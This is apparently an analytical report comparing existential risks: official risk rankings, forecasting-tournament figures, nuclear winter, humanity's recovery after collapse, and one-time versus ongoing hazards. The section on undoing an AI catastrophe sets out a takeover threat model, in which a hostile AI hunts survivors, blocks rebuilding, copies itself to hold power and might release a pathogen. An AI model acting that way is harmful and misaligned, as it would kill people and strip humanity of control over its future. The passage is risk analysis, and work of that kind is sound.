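| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C |
| Pandemics | No single figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood |
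| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact with global devastation in about 10 million years |

Most of these figures are likelihoods of events, not of existential catastrophes. One supereruption every 15,000 years is about a 0.7% chance per century. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes at 0.01%, which is consistent with that rate if roughly one supereruption in 67 causes an existential catastrophe.

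Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. They expect the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to grow over the next decade. AI risk also seems to them to be growing, but they could not say with any confidence by how much. Their summary lists AI's consequences as first amplifying nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, then destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure, and possibly causing "human disempowerment". It lists human extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and of a large asteroid impact, but not of AI.

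Their reasons for refusing to compare the hazards by probability count against every risk budget that includes AI. They argue that the evidence is too thin, and that formal methods of collecting expert opinion would probably fall short for a hazard this new. For the foreseeable future, they would have low confidence in anyone's probability for such a risk. They also argue that the hazards come from such different processes that putting them all on one scale would hide more than it showed. Instead, they describe how each catastrophe might unfold and how well anyone understands each step, which also helps officials see where they could intervene.

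That is a reasonable way to plan for one hazard at a time, but it doesn't help much with dividing money among six. That decision depends on some idea of how likely each hazard is, even if nobody writes it down. Willis and colleagues recommend research where the uncertainty is large and detailed plans where the evidence is adequate. For AI this suggests research first, which would be sensible if the danger is decades away but risky if it is close.

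In 2021, a year before the Act, the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, a long-range forecast that named runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as existential risks that people could create. The council did not rank them either.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders, publishes a ranking of risks based on a survey of its network in business, universities, governments and civil society. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) used 1,302 answers from a survey conducted in August and September 2025.

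Respondents rated the likely impact of each of 33 risks from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum ranked the risks by average score for each period. Neither ranking includes a separate estimate of probability.

The World Economic Forum's 2026 ranking placed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th among risks over two years and fifth over ten, behind extreme weather, the loss of biodiversity and ecosystems, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation. In both the 2024 and 2025 editions, AI was sixth on the ten-year list and near the bottom of the two-year list. In 2022 the only technological risk in the ten-year top ten was a broader item on adverse technological advances, in eighth place, according to the Forum's article *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World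 Economic Forum, 2024) devoted a section of its ten-year chapter to AI, titled "AI in charge".

The World Economic Forum suggests two explanations for the jump from 30th to fifth. Respondents may think the dangers of AI are still fairly distant, or they may count current dangers under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the two-year rank understates how much AI worries them.

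The same survey gave a very different result for the near future. Respondents each picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth, chosen by only 4% of them, or about 50 people. A small, worried minority can put a risk in the top ten on a question like that, whereas a high average severity score requires broad agreement.

It is also unclear what the severity scores measure. If respondents had rated only how bad each event would be, the item for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons should have scored near the top. It is missing from both top tens, while pollution is in both. Respondents probably lowered their scores for disasters they considered unlikely. If so, each score mixes severity with probability, in proportions that may differ between respondents.

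### The United Nations' Global Risk Report

For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about the likelihood and severity of 28 risks, and combined the two into an importance score. AI and other frontier technologies ranked 17th, with a score of 31.0. Inaction on climate change ranked first, with 37.2, and an event in space ranked last, with 23.4.

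The scores in the middle are close together. Weapons of mass destruction were 16th with 31.1, a new pandemic 12th with 32.1 and large-scale war tenth with 32.6. AI would have been in the top ten if its score had been 1.7 points higher. It did reach the top ten among respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and in North Africa and Western Asia, but not among those in Europe and North America, even though most research on global catastrophic risk comes from Britain and the United States.

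The survey also asked when each risk would do significant harm to a large part of humanity. For AI, 42% of respondents chose 2025 to 2031, more than for any other risk. IISD's headline, *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, is based on this finding, which is about timing and does not rank AI first overall.

But the ranking for those years favours risks that people expect soon but haven't seen yet. Misinformation could hardly have ranked first, because 84% of respondents said it was already doing such harm, which left at most 16% to choose a later date. The 42% is evidence that many people expect serious trouble from AI within a few years, but not that they thought AI more dangerous in those years than misinformation or climate change.

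Respondents also judged how well international institutions can identify, reduce and respond to each risk. AI scored 4.1 for preparedness, slightly below the average of 4.3. The United Nations therefore included it among 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. The list also includes new pandemics, but not weapons of mass destruction or climate inaction. The Secretary-General has promised a second edition by December 2026.

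### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock combines all hazards into a single reading. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, introduced the clock in 1947, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets it each year after consulting a second board that includes several Nobel laureates. The members compare the current danger to humanity with the danger a year ago and in earlier years back to 1947.

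The Doomsday Clock's setting is neither a probability of catastrophe nor a forecast of when one will happen. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, where it had been for two years. The furthest it has been from midnight since then is 17 minutes, in 1991, after the Cold War ended.

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The accompanying statement discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI, and begins with the nuclear danger. The board is mainly concerned that AI could worsen other problems by helping people design biological weapons, spreading false information, and making military decisions faster and less reliable. It recommends rules to stop people from using AI to create biological threats, and talks between the United States, Russia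 and China about AI in their armed forces, especially in the control of nuclear weapons.

The board doesn't publish a weight for each hazard, so nobody can work out how much of the four-second move was due to AI. The board didn't name AI as the greatest danger, which is some evidence of its members' opinion, but an organisation founded to warn about nuclear weapons might be expected to put them first.

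### Why these rankings differ from existential-risk budgets

The most important difference is that these scales cap severity. On the British grid, a long failure of the water supply and a disease that killed everyone would both score 5. On the World Economic Forum's scale, a respondent who expects AI to cause high unemployment and one who expects it to end civilisation can both answer 7. A scale that stops at "catastrophic" cannot show whether the harm is permanent, and much of AI's lead in the risk budgets depends on permanence.

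The British method also leaves out highly unlikely extremes, such as an existential catastrophe, because it scores only a reasonable worst case. That makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds or emergency generators to have ready.

Short horizons also have a large effect. If Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI were spread evenly over the century, a crude assumption for a new technology, it would be about 0.5% over five years, in the second-lowest band of the British grid. All the other risks in his table would be below 0.2%, in the lowest band, so engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 would be in the same band as stellar explosions at 1 in a billion.

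Converting the register's five-year figures to a century shows how mild its top risk is by Ord's standards. A 5–25% chance of a pandemic in five years becomes a chance of between 64% and almost 100% in a century, if the rate stays the same. Ord gives natural pandemics a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in that century. The British officials and Ord could still agree about how often bad pandemics happen, because Ord's estimate covers only those that cause an existential catastrophe.

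Rankings also depend on how a survey defines its items. Environmental problems take up half of the World Economic Forum's ten-year top ten because the survey divides them into several risks that each score high. The survey groups nuclear, chemical and biological weapons into one item. Its AI item is broad enough to include harms unrelated to a system seizing control.

### Whether they are evidence about the order

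The best reason to take the official rankings seriously is that they come from people outside the Oxford circle that produced the best-known risk budgets. The United Nations surveyed people in 136 countries, and British officials can use intelligence that no academic has seen. If AI were as dangerous as Ord believes, one might expect some of them to have noticed.

Short-range assessments can also provide a partial check on long-range ones. A pandemic or nuclear war that ends civilisation would begin as the kind of event the British register covers, so a well-founded change in the register's likelihood for either should affect the existential estimate. The check works less well for AI, because the harms most respondents have seen, such as false information and automated cyber attacks, differ in kind from a machine taking control. They could become much worse without making a takeover more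 likely.

The case against using the rankings is that AI's position depends so much on the question. In a single survey, the same respondents ranked it eighth, 30th and fifth on three different questions. Someone could quote the 30th place to show that AI worries are exaggerated, or the fifth to show the opposite, though none of the questions was about extinction.

Critics who question AI's place among existential risks also cannot cite these lists selectively, because the hazards they usually rank above AI do not clearly rank above it here either.

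| Ranking | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear weapons or war |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2026 | Not scored | Catastrophic, 5–25% | Significant, 1–5% (miscalculation between other countries) |
| World Economic Forum, two years | 30th of 33 | 27th | Outside the top ten |
| World Economic Forum, ten years | 5th of 33 | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| United Nations, importance | 17th of 28 | 12th | 16th (all weapons of mass destruction) |
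| RAND, for the US government | Not ranked | Not ranked | Not ranked |

If the United Nations survey is evidence that AI is not the greatest existential risk, it is almost equally strong evidence that nuclear weapons are not. Taken as a ranking of existential risks, the survey would put large-scale pollution, which came second, far ahead of both. Few people on either side of the argument over AI would accept that, since pollution has no obvious way of killing everyone or permanently ending civilisation.

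These lists strengthen the case for concern about pandemics more than about any other hazard. Pandemics tie with one other risk at the top of the British grid and score higher than AI in the United Nations survey. These rankings support the view that a severe pandemic is likely in the coming decades, for which there is already good historical evidence. The official assessments give no estimate of how often such a pandemic would leave humanity unable to recover. Of the bodies discussed here, only the RAND team considered recovery from global catastrophes in any detail, and it reported low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether people would rebuild after civilisation collapsed.

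## Whether humanity could recover from each catastrophe

A hazard's existential risk depends on both how likely the catastrophe is and how likely humanity is never to recover from it. Nuclear war and pandemics could kill billions of people, but either would probably leave survivors, whose situation would improve as the soot settled or the disease ran out of people to infect. A hostile AI could keep acting against the survivors for as long as it lasted. It could also take control without killing many people, and humanity would still lose its future.

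The main argument for ranking AI above hazards that seem more likely to kill a large part of humanity is that people would rebuild after a war or a plague but could not undo an AI takeover. There is little direct evidence for either claim.

### How often a catastrophe would kill everyone

The 2022 tournament gives a rough measure of how the hazards differ, though only for extinction. The table shows each group's median for extinction as a percentage of its median for a global catastrophe.

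| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1% |

Superforecasters rate AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction only because their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill everyone. The specialists' medians imply that an AI catastrophe is 1.5 times as likely to happen as a nuclear one and, if it happens, 3.6 times as likely to kill everyone.

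These ratios are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 0.004% and 2%. The medians are 4% and 0.1%, which implies that 2.5% of catastrophes kill everyone. But two of the forecasters put that share at 10%, and the third puts it at 0.1%. The specialists' pathogen ratios are even less reliable, because they come from only seven people.

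The nuclear ratio also depends on the forecast period, and the difference is hard to explain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the superforecasters' medians imply that 1 in 500 nuclear catastrophes by 2030 would kill everyone, compared with 1 in 54 by 2100. Yet they forecast that arsenals would grow only slightly, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Some may have expected deadlier weapons later in the century, but people also struggle to give consistent estimates of probabilities as small as 0.001%.

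*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* estimates the risk in steps instead of using ratios of medians. It starts from Metaculus forecasts of disasters that kill 10% or 95% of people, then applies separate guesses about whether the collapse of civilisation would kill the survivors. A reader can dispute one step without rejecting the others, though every step is still a judgement.

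### Nuclear winter and famine

The famine that might follow a nuclear war would kill far more people than the bombs. Burning cities produce soot, and the air rising from a large enough fire carries it upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. There it blocks sunlight, making the ground below colder and drier. In this nuclear winter, crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

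Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) estimate in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that about 6 billion people would starve after a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They assume that international food trade stops, that no food is wasted, and that people eat half the livestock in the first year. They also assume that each country gives as many people as it can enough food to stay active, and that the rest starve.

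The estimate builds on work that Xia, Robock and colleagues published in 2022. They fed the cooling projected by a climate model into crop and fishery models to estimate the calories available in each country. In their models, 150 million tonnes of soot cut the calories from crops by about 90% within four years. Five million tonnes, from a small war between India and Pakistan, cut them by 7%, which would still be the largest drop since records began in 1961.

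Even in the worst case in the 2022 study, roughly a billion people were still alive after two years. The study started from the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion, of whom the bombs killed 360 million and famine more than 5 billion. Australia had enough food because its wheat harvest held up in the cold. That supports the tournament participants who expected remote populations to survive.

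Robock and colleagues think such models understate the harm because the models leave out the loss of fertiliser, seed, transport and social order, as well as radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Researchers at Penn State have since estimated how the extra ultraviolet light would affect corn. According to PreventionWeb, the ultraviolet light would peak six to eight years after a global war and bring the worst-case fall in corn production to 87%.

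Fallout would also reach remote countries. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material from a regional war fell in the Southern Hemisphere. The simulation doesn't establish that the dose there would be lethal.

The famine models, however, allow for only a few kinds of adaptation. Researchers have proposed moving cold-tolerant crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and growing protein in bioreactors. These measures might feed many of the people who starve in the models, if enough industry and cooperation survived to carry them out.

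### The dispute over soot

Climate modellers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review the US Congress requested from the National Academies (2025), found especially large uncertainty about fires, the smoke they produce, and how societies would respond to the damage. Nobody knows how much material in a modern city would burn, or whether the blast would spread the fires or bury them in rubble.

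Two teams disagreed about how the climate would respond to a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. Mills and colleagues, at universities and a civilian research centre, found global cooling. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire before modelling the climate. Their paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), found that most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to persist, and that temperature changes were small, short-lived and mainly around the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to how each team treated the soot and the kind of fire it expected.

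A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), found that either result was possible. The team modelled individual smoke plumes and put their soot into a global climate model. ZME Science reports that simulated fires in dense cities lowered global temperatures by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. The disagreement is therefore mainly about fuel, and settling it would require surveys of what modern cities contain and how it burns.

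In the Exeter simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, and the effects lasted about six years. Few modellers doubt that soot in the stratosphere would strongly affect the climate, and the simulation is good evidence for this, but it is weaker evidence about whether the soot would get there.

Sceptics also question the choice of targets. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* argues that modellers have combined several small exaggerations into a large one. For example, they assume that each side aims for the greatest possible firestorms. The paper's author admits that he may have combined small underestimates in the same way. The National Academies found that a country would more plausibly use around half its arsenal than all of it. Their largest suggested scenario has 2,000 warheads, whereas the 150-million-tonne scenario has 4,400, all on urban targets.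 The estimate of 6 billion deaths is therefore close to a worst case.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, observes that university scientists have generally found severe cooling and weapons-laboratory scientists have generally doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike credible, and that a first strike makes less sense if the smoke would starve the attacker. Some tournament participants instead suspected that arms-control campaigners had produced most of the alarming research. Either motive could bias a model, but identifying a motive does not help estimate how much of a city would burn. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

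In the tournament, nuclear specialists and superforecasters disagreed much less about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe than about the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear war.

The dispute over soot matters less for existential risk than the difference in death tolls suggests. If the sceptics are right, a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people and leave most of the world's farms working. If Robock and colleagues are right, it would kill most people but leave more than a billion alive, and whether humanity recovered would depend on what happened to those survivors.

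### Pandemics

A pandemic kills people but leaves their tools, buildings and farmland intact. It also tends to become less dangerous as it spreads, because the disease needs new people to infect and survivors often gain immunity. Groups that learn of the danger in time can isolate themselves on islands, in remote settlements or in purpose-built refuges.

Past epidemics give mixed evidence about recovery. Tournament participants, whose arguments Williams summarises, pointed out that many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure, as smallpox did in the Americas. People now travel so widely that a whole population would lack immunity to a natural disease only if the disease were new to humans. But an engineered disease could be designed to be new, and fast travel could spread it to many places before anyone knew to isolate.

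Superforecasters and biorisk specialists disagree sharply about how far such a pandemic could go. Their medians for an engineered pathogen by 2100 make this clearer at three levels of severity:

| Deaths | Superforecasters | Biorisk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humans | 4% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% of humans | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups thought a pandemic that kills 1% of people was several times as likely as one that kills 10%. The specialists' figures imply that a pandemic that has killed 10% is about as likely to go on to kill everyone as one that has killed 1% is to reach 10%. The superforecasters' figures imply that going from 10% to everyone is far less likely than going from 1% to 10%.

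Isolation, immunity and refuges are reasons to favour the superforecasters' view. The specialists may have had in mind a deliberate campaign in which attackers release more than one disease or target people who have isolated themselves. But their estimate fits poorly with their other answers, since the median specialist expected no biological attacks that killed more than 100,000 people before 2050. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular routes to disaster, or may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, the specialists' high ratio for pathogens partly reflects how likely humanity would be to recover from an AI attack.

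### From collapse to extinction

Few people have studied what would happen to the survivors of a global catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. In her written analysis, she considers three disasters and asks whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. By collapse she means that industrial farming, power, clean water, transport and government fail almost everywhere for more than six months.

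| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure destroyed, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure destroyed, more severe winter | Fairly unlikely |

The middle case is close to the worst famine estimates for nuclear war. Rodriguez expects survivors to live at first on stored food and goods, giving them one to ten years to learn to farm and fish. The skies would clear within about a decade. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

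Rodriguez is optimistic partly because she thinks the species could survive with few people. She puts the minimum viable population, below which inbreeding becomes a serious threat, at 100 to 1,000 people. Wiblin and Harris (2021), who interviewed her, report that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to repopulate the world. Rodriguez notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. That example shows that a small gene pool can recover, but those 350 people lived among working farms and towns, so it is weak evidence about whether 350 people could feed themselves in a ruined world.

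The stronger part of her argument is about separate groups of survivors. Suppose 8 million people survive in *n* groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99ⁿ.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
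| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming results in the last two rows hold only if a group of 100,000 or a million people has a 99% chance of losing every member. Rodriguez finds that implausible, because the group would survive if only a small fraction of it found food and had children.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that each group survives or dies independently of the others. A drought may kill one group and spare the next, but a nuclear winter cools the whole planet, and a pandemic can travel from group to group. If there is a 10% chance that some common cause kills everyone, the chance of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. Fear of infection could also keep groups apart for so long that each becomes too small to survive. Rodriguez lists this as one of her main doubts about the 99.99% case.

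Survivors would also need skills that most people no longer have. Rodriguez notes that well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. But she points out that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest still had land and seed, at least 50 million people could grow their own food. This is a good argument that humanity could recover from a pandemic, but it is weaker for a nuclear winter, because farmers' knowledge of their local climate would not apply for several years.

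### Rebuilding an industrial civilisation

Humanity could avoid extinction but never recover, if the survivors' descendants never got beyond subsistence farming. Rodriguez's analysis leaves out this possibility, but the philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future*. The video channel A Happier World summarises his chapter on collapse and adds some examples.

If 99% of people died, 80 million would be left, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. These survivors would be far better off than people were then, with machines to copy, buildings to use and libraries to read. Some of them would probably be engineers and chemists. According to the summary, humanity would probably rebuild its industry, though this could take centuries.

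The historical examples are encouraging but fairly weak evidence that humanity could recover. Hiroshima had trains running within days of the bombing and regained its population within a decade, but the rest of Japan could help. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which left its farms and workshops standing. Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after its decline. No past collapse killed more than a fifth of the world's people, so there is no example of a recovery without help from places that escaped the disaster.

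Surviving knowledge is probably the best reason for optimism about recovery. Re-creating a technology is easier for people who know that it works and have an example to take apart. How much knowledge and equipment survived would depend on the disaster. A pandemic that killed 99% of people at random would leave about one in every hundred engineers alive and their factories intact. A nuclear war would destroy cities, including a large share of the specialists, universities and factories in them. Paper also decays and machines rust, so a recovery that took centuries could not rely on them throughout.

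Fuel is a more serious worry. The first industrial economies grew on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without easily accessible coal, since renewable energy might be difficult to build at first. They could burn wood and charcoal, dam rivers and salvage refined metal, but no society has industrialised that way. If people keep burning the accessible coal, a collapse late in the century would be harder to recover from than one today.

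These doubts could affect AI's place in the ranking, because the superforecasters' extinction figures don't count catastrophes whose survivors never rebuild. If 9.5% of nuclear catastrophes ended civilisation for good, the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe would imply a 0.38% chance of permanent collapse, the same as their figure for extinction from AI. On the specialists' figures, the two risks would be equal if 37.5% of nuclear catastrophes ended civilisation for good.

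Someone could reach 9.5% without extreme pessimism, for example by assuming that half of nuclear catastrophes would cause a global collapse and about a fifth of collapses would be permanent. This is higher than the literature on recovery suggests, but that literature is too limited to rule it out. A fair comparison would also have to raise AI's figure to include takeovers that leave people alive.

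### A worse world, or the same dangers again

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, is less reassured by the prospect of recovery. Summarising the chapter's conclusions in a comment on A Happier World's video, he agrees that a catastrophe is unlikely to cause either extinction or permanent collapse, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for humanity's later progress than today's.

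A risk budget counts a change only if it is permanent and terrible enough to be an unrecoverable dystopia. It leaves out lesser damage, however likely. Suppose that 2% of nuclear wars destroyed humanity's future and the other 98% left it 10% less valuable. The probability of an existential catastrophe after a war would be 2%, but the expected loss would be 11.8% of the future's value, nearly six times as much. Denkenberger's high estimate for nuclear war is of expected loss.

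It is hard to say which values would emerge. Survivors of a war might accept harsh rulers who could guarantee food, and those rulers' successors might control the recovery. Survivors might also build stronger safeguards than the world has now. Belfield's concern is a reason to treat recovery as a partial loss, but no one knows how large that loss would be.

A rebuilt civilisation could also collapse again. Let *r* be the chance that people rebuild after a collapse, and *c* the chance that any industrial civilisation collapses before it becomes permanently safe. If *r* and *c* stay the same each time, the chance that humanity never becomes safe after one collapse is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *rc*). The table uses an invented value of 90% for *r* and compares a world that has just had a nuclear war with one that has not.

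| Chance that a civilisation collapses before it is safe | Never safe, without the war | Never safe, after the war | Added by the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| 50% | 9% | 18% | 9 points |
| 90% | 47% | 53% | 5 points |

The risk of repeated disasters worsens humanity's prospects with or without a nuclear war, so the war itself adds less harm when later collapses are likely anyway. That survivors would face the same dangers again is therefore not enough reason to rank nuclear war higher. It becomes a reason if each recovery is harder than the last, which is quite possible if every civilisation uses up more of the accessible fuel.

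### Whether people could undo an AI catastrophe

The damage from many AI disasters might be no more permanent than the damage from a war. If a weaker AI system crashed power grids, or a terrorist used AI to kill millions, survivors would have to rebuild much as they would after a nuclear war, and they would face no lasting enemy.

A hostile AI that stayed active would undermine the arguments that humanity would recover. Rodriguez expects some groups to survive because groups in different places seldom all fail at once, but an AI that searched for survivors would threaten every group at the same time. It would not fade over a decade as soot does, and it could keep survivors from using the machines and libraries they would need to rebuild. If it aimed to stay in power, it would have a reason to prevent recovery even if it did not aim to kill anyone.

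But the AI would have to keep running, as RAND's researchers pointed out. It would need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and if it destroyed the economy before it could supply these itself, it might fail before the last humans died. An AI that kept people alive to work for it would avoid that problem but would depend on people who might turn against it. Several AIs with different aims might also fight one another, which could give humans a chance to survive.

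Human dictatorships have all ended or changed eventually, but they are a limited guide to how long an AI's rule would last, because dictators age, die and depend on followers who have ambitions of their own. An AI could copy itself and might pass on its goals unchanged. It is unknown whether it could keep them fixed for thousands of years, and Fodor and Shah made almost opposite guesses about the chance that its rule would be permanent.

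This objection matters more for Ord's figure than for the tournament's, which covers only extinction, and extinction can't be reversed. Ord's 1 in 10 also includes permanent control by an AI, though in principle it already excludes any takeover that would eventually fail. If Ord had mistakenly included such takeovers, and two thirds of the AI catastrophes he counted were reversible, his AI figure would fall to about 1 in 30, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. For it to fall to his figure for nuclear war, 99% of them would have to be reversible.

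## A single dangerous transition against a hazard that recurs every year

Nuclear weapons could destroy humanity's future in any year they exist. In Ord's AI scenario, most of the danger would come once, when people first build systems more capable than themselves and either keep or lose control of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the first kind of danger a state risk and the second a step risk.

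The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example of an ongoing hazard. If nobody learns to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. Taking twice as long over a transition doesn't generally double the risk.

If an ongoing hazard has the same probability *h* every year, the chance that it strikes within *T* years is

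1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

At 0.1% a year, that comes to 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. For a transition, the chance of catastrophe is

*q* × *r*

where *q* is the chance that the transition happens within the period and *r* is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Ord's figure for AI is roughly 50% × 20%, or 10%. A longer period can raise *q* as far as 100%, but it doesn't change *r*, so on these figures AI risk can never exceed 20%.

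Over a few years, an ongoing hazard may therefore be the larger risk, because it applies from today while the transition may still be years away. Over several decades, the transition becomes likely, and its risk can exceed that of the ongoing hazard. Over a long enough period, the ongoing hazard must become the larger risk again, because its cumulative probability keeps rising towards 100%.

Some hazards combine a transition with an ongoing risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that left an ongoing hazard behind. Nuclear war is therefore both human-made and ongoing, which weakens an argument in the EA Forum entry. The entry associates ongoing hazards with nature and transitions with human activity, and concludes that transitions make up most existential risk because human-made risks are so much larger than natural ones. Engineered pandemics are also hard to classify. Learning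 to make a dangerous pathogen is a transition, but somebody could misuse the knowledge in any later year.

### How the forecast period changes the order

The 2022 tournament asked about 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100. These are the medians that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report for AI and nuclear weapons:

| Outcome and group | Hazard | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
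| Extinction, superforecasters | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, domain experts | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, domain experts | Nuclear weapons | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
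| Catastrophe, domain experts | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | Nuclear weapons | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. By 2050 AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons, and by 2100 five times. The domain experts' medians are equal for 2030, then put AI nine times ahead for 2050 and between five and six times ahead for 2100. (The tie is between two different groups of specialists.)

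The ranking of risks also depends on the period for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The domain experts put nuclear weapons first for 2030 and AI first for 2050. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in every period, but they rated them 50 times as likely as AI to cause such a catastrophe by 2030 and less than twice as likely by 2100.

Dividing the risk added in each interval by the number of years gives a rough yearly rate. For catastrophe, the rates fit Bostrom's distinction fairly well:

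| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear weapons, domain experts | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI, domain experts | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.14% |

The nuclear rate barely changes before 2050 and then falls slightly, roughly as one would expect of an ongoing hazard. The AI rate starts low, jumps after 2030 and falls after 2050, as it would if forecasters expected a dangerous transition around mid-century but disagreed about the date.

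The extinction forecasts fit this pattern less well. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.001% by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100, but a constant yearly rate would give only about 0.01% by 2100. Their yearly rate for extinction from AI was also still rising after 2050, while the AI specialists' rate peaked between 2030 and 2050.

All of these forecasts date from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2030 figures are the most likely to be out of date, because they depend almost entirely on what people then expected AI to be able to do within eight years. They are also so small that the tenfold gap may not mean much.

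### How long nuclear risk would take to catch up

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. The number of centuries *n* that it would need to accumulate to his 1 in 10 for AI satisfies

0.999^*n* = 0.9

which gives *n* = ln 0.9 / ln 0.999, or about 105 centuries. That is nearly as long as people have farmed. If someone is bound to build very capable AI eventually, AI's one-time risk rises to 20% and nuclear war needs about 223 centuries to match it.

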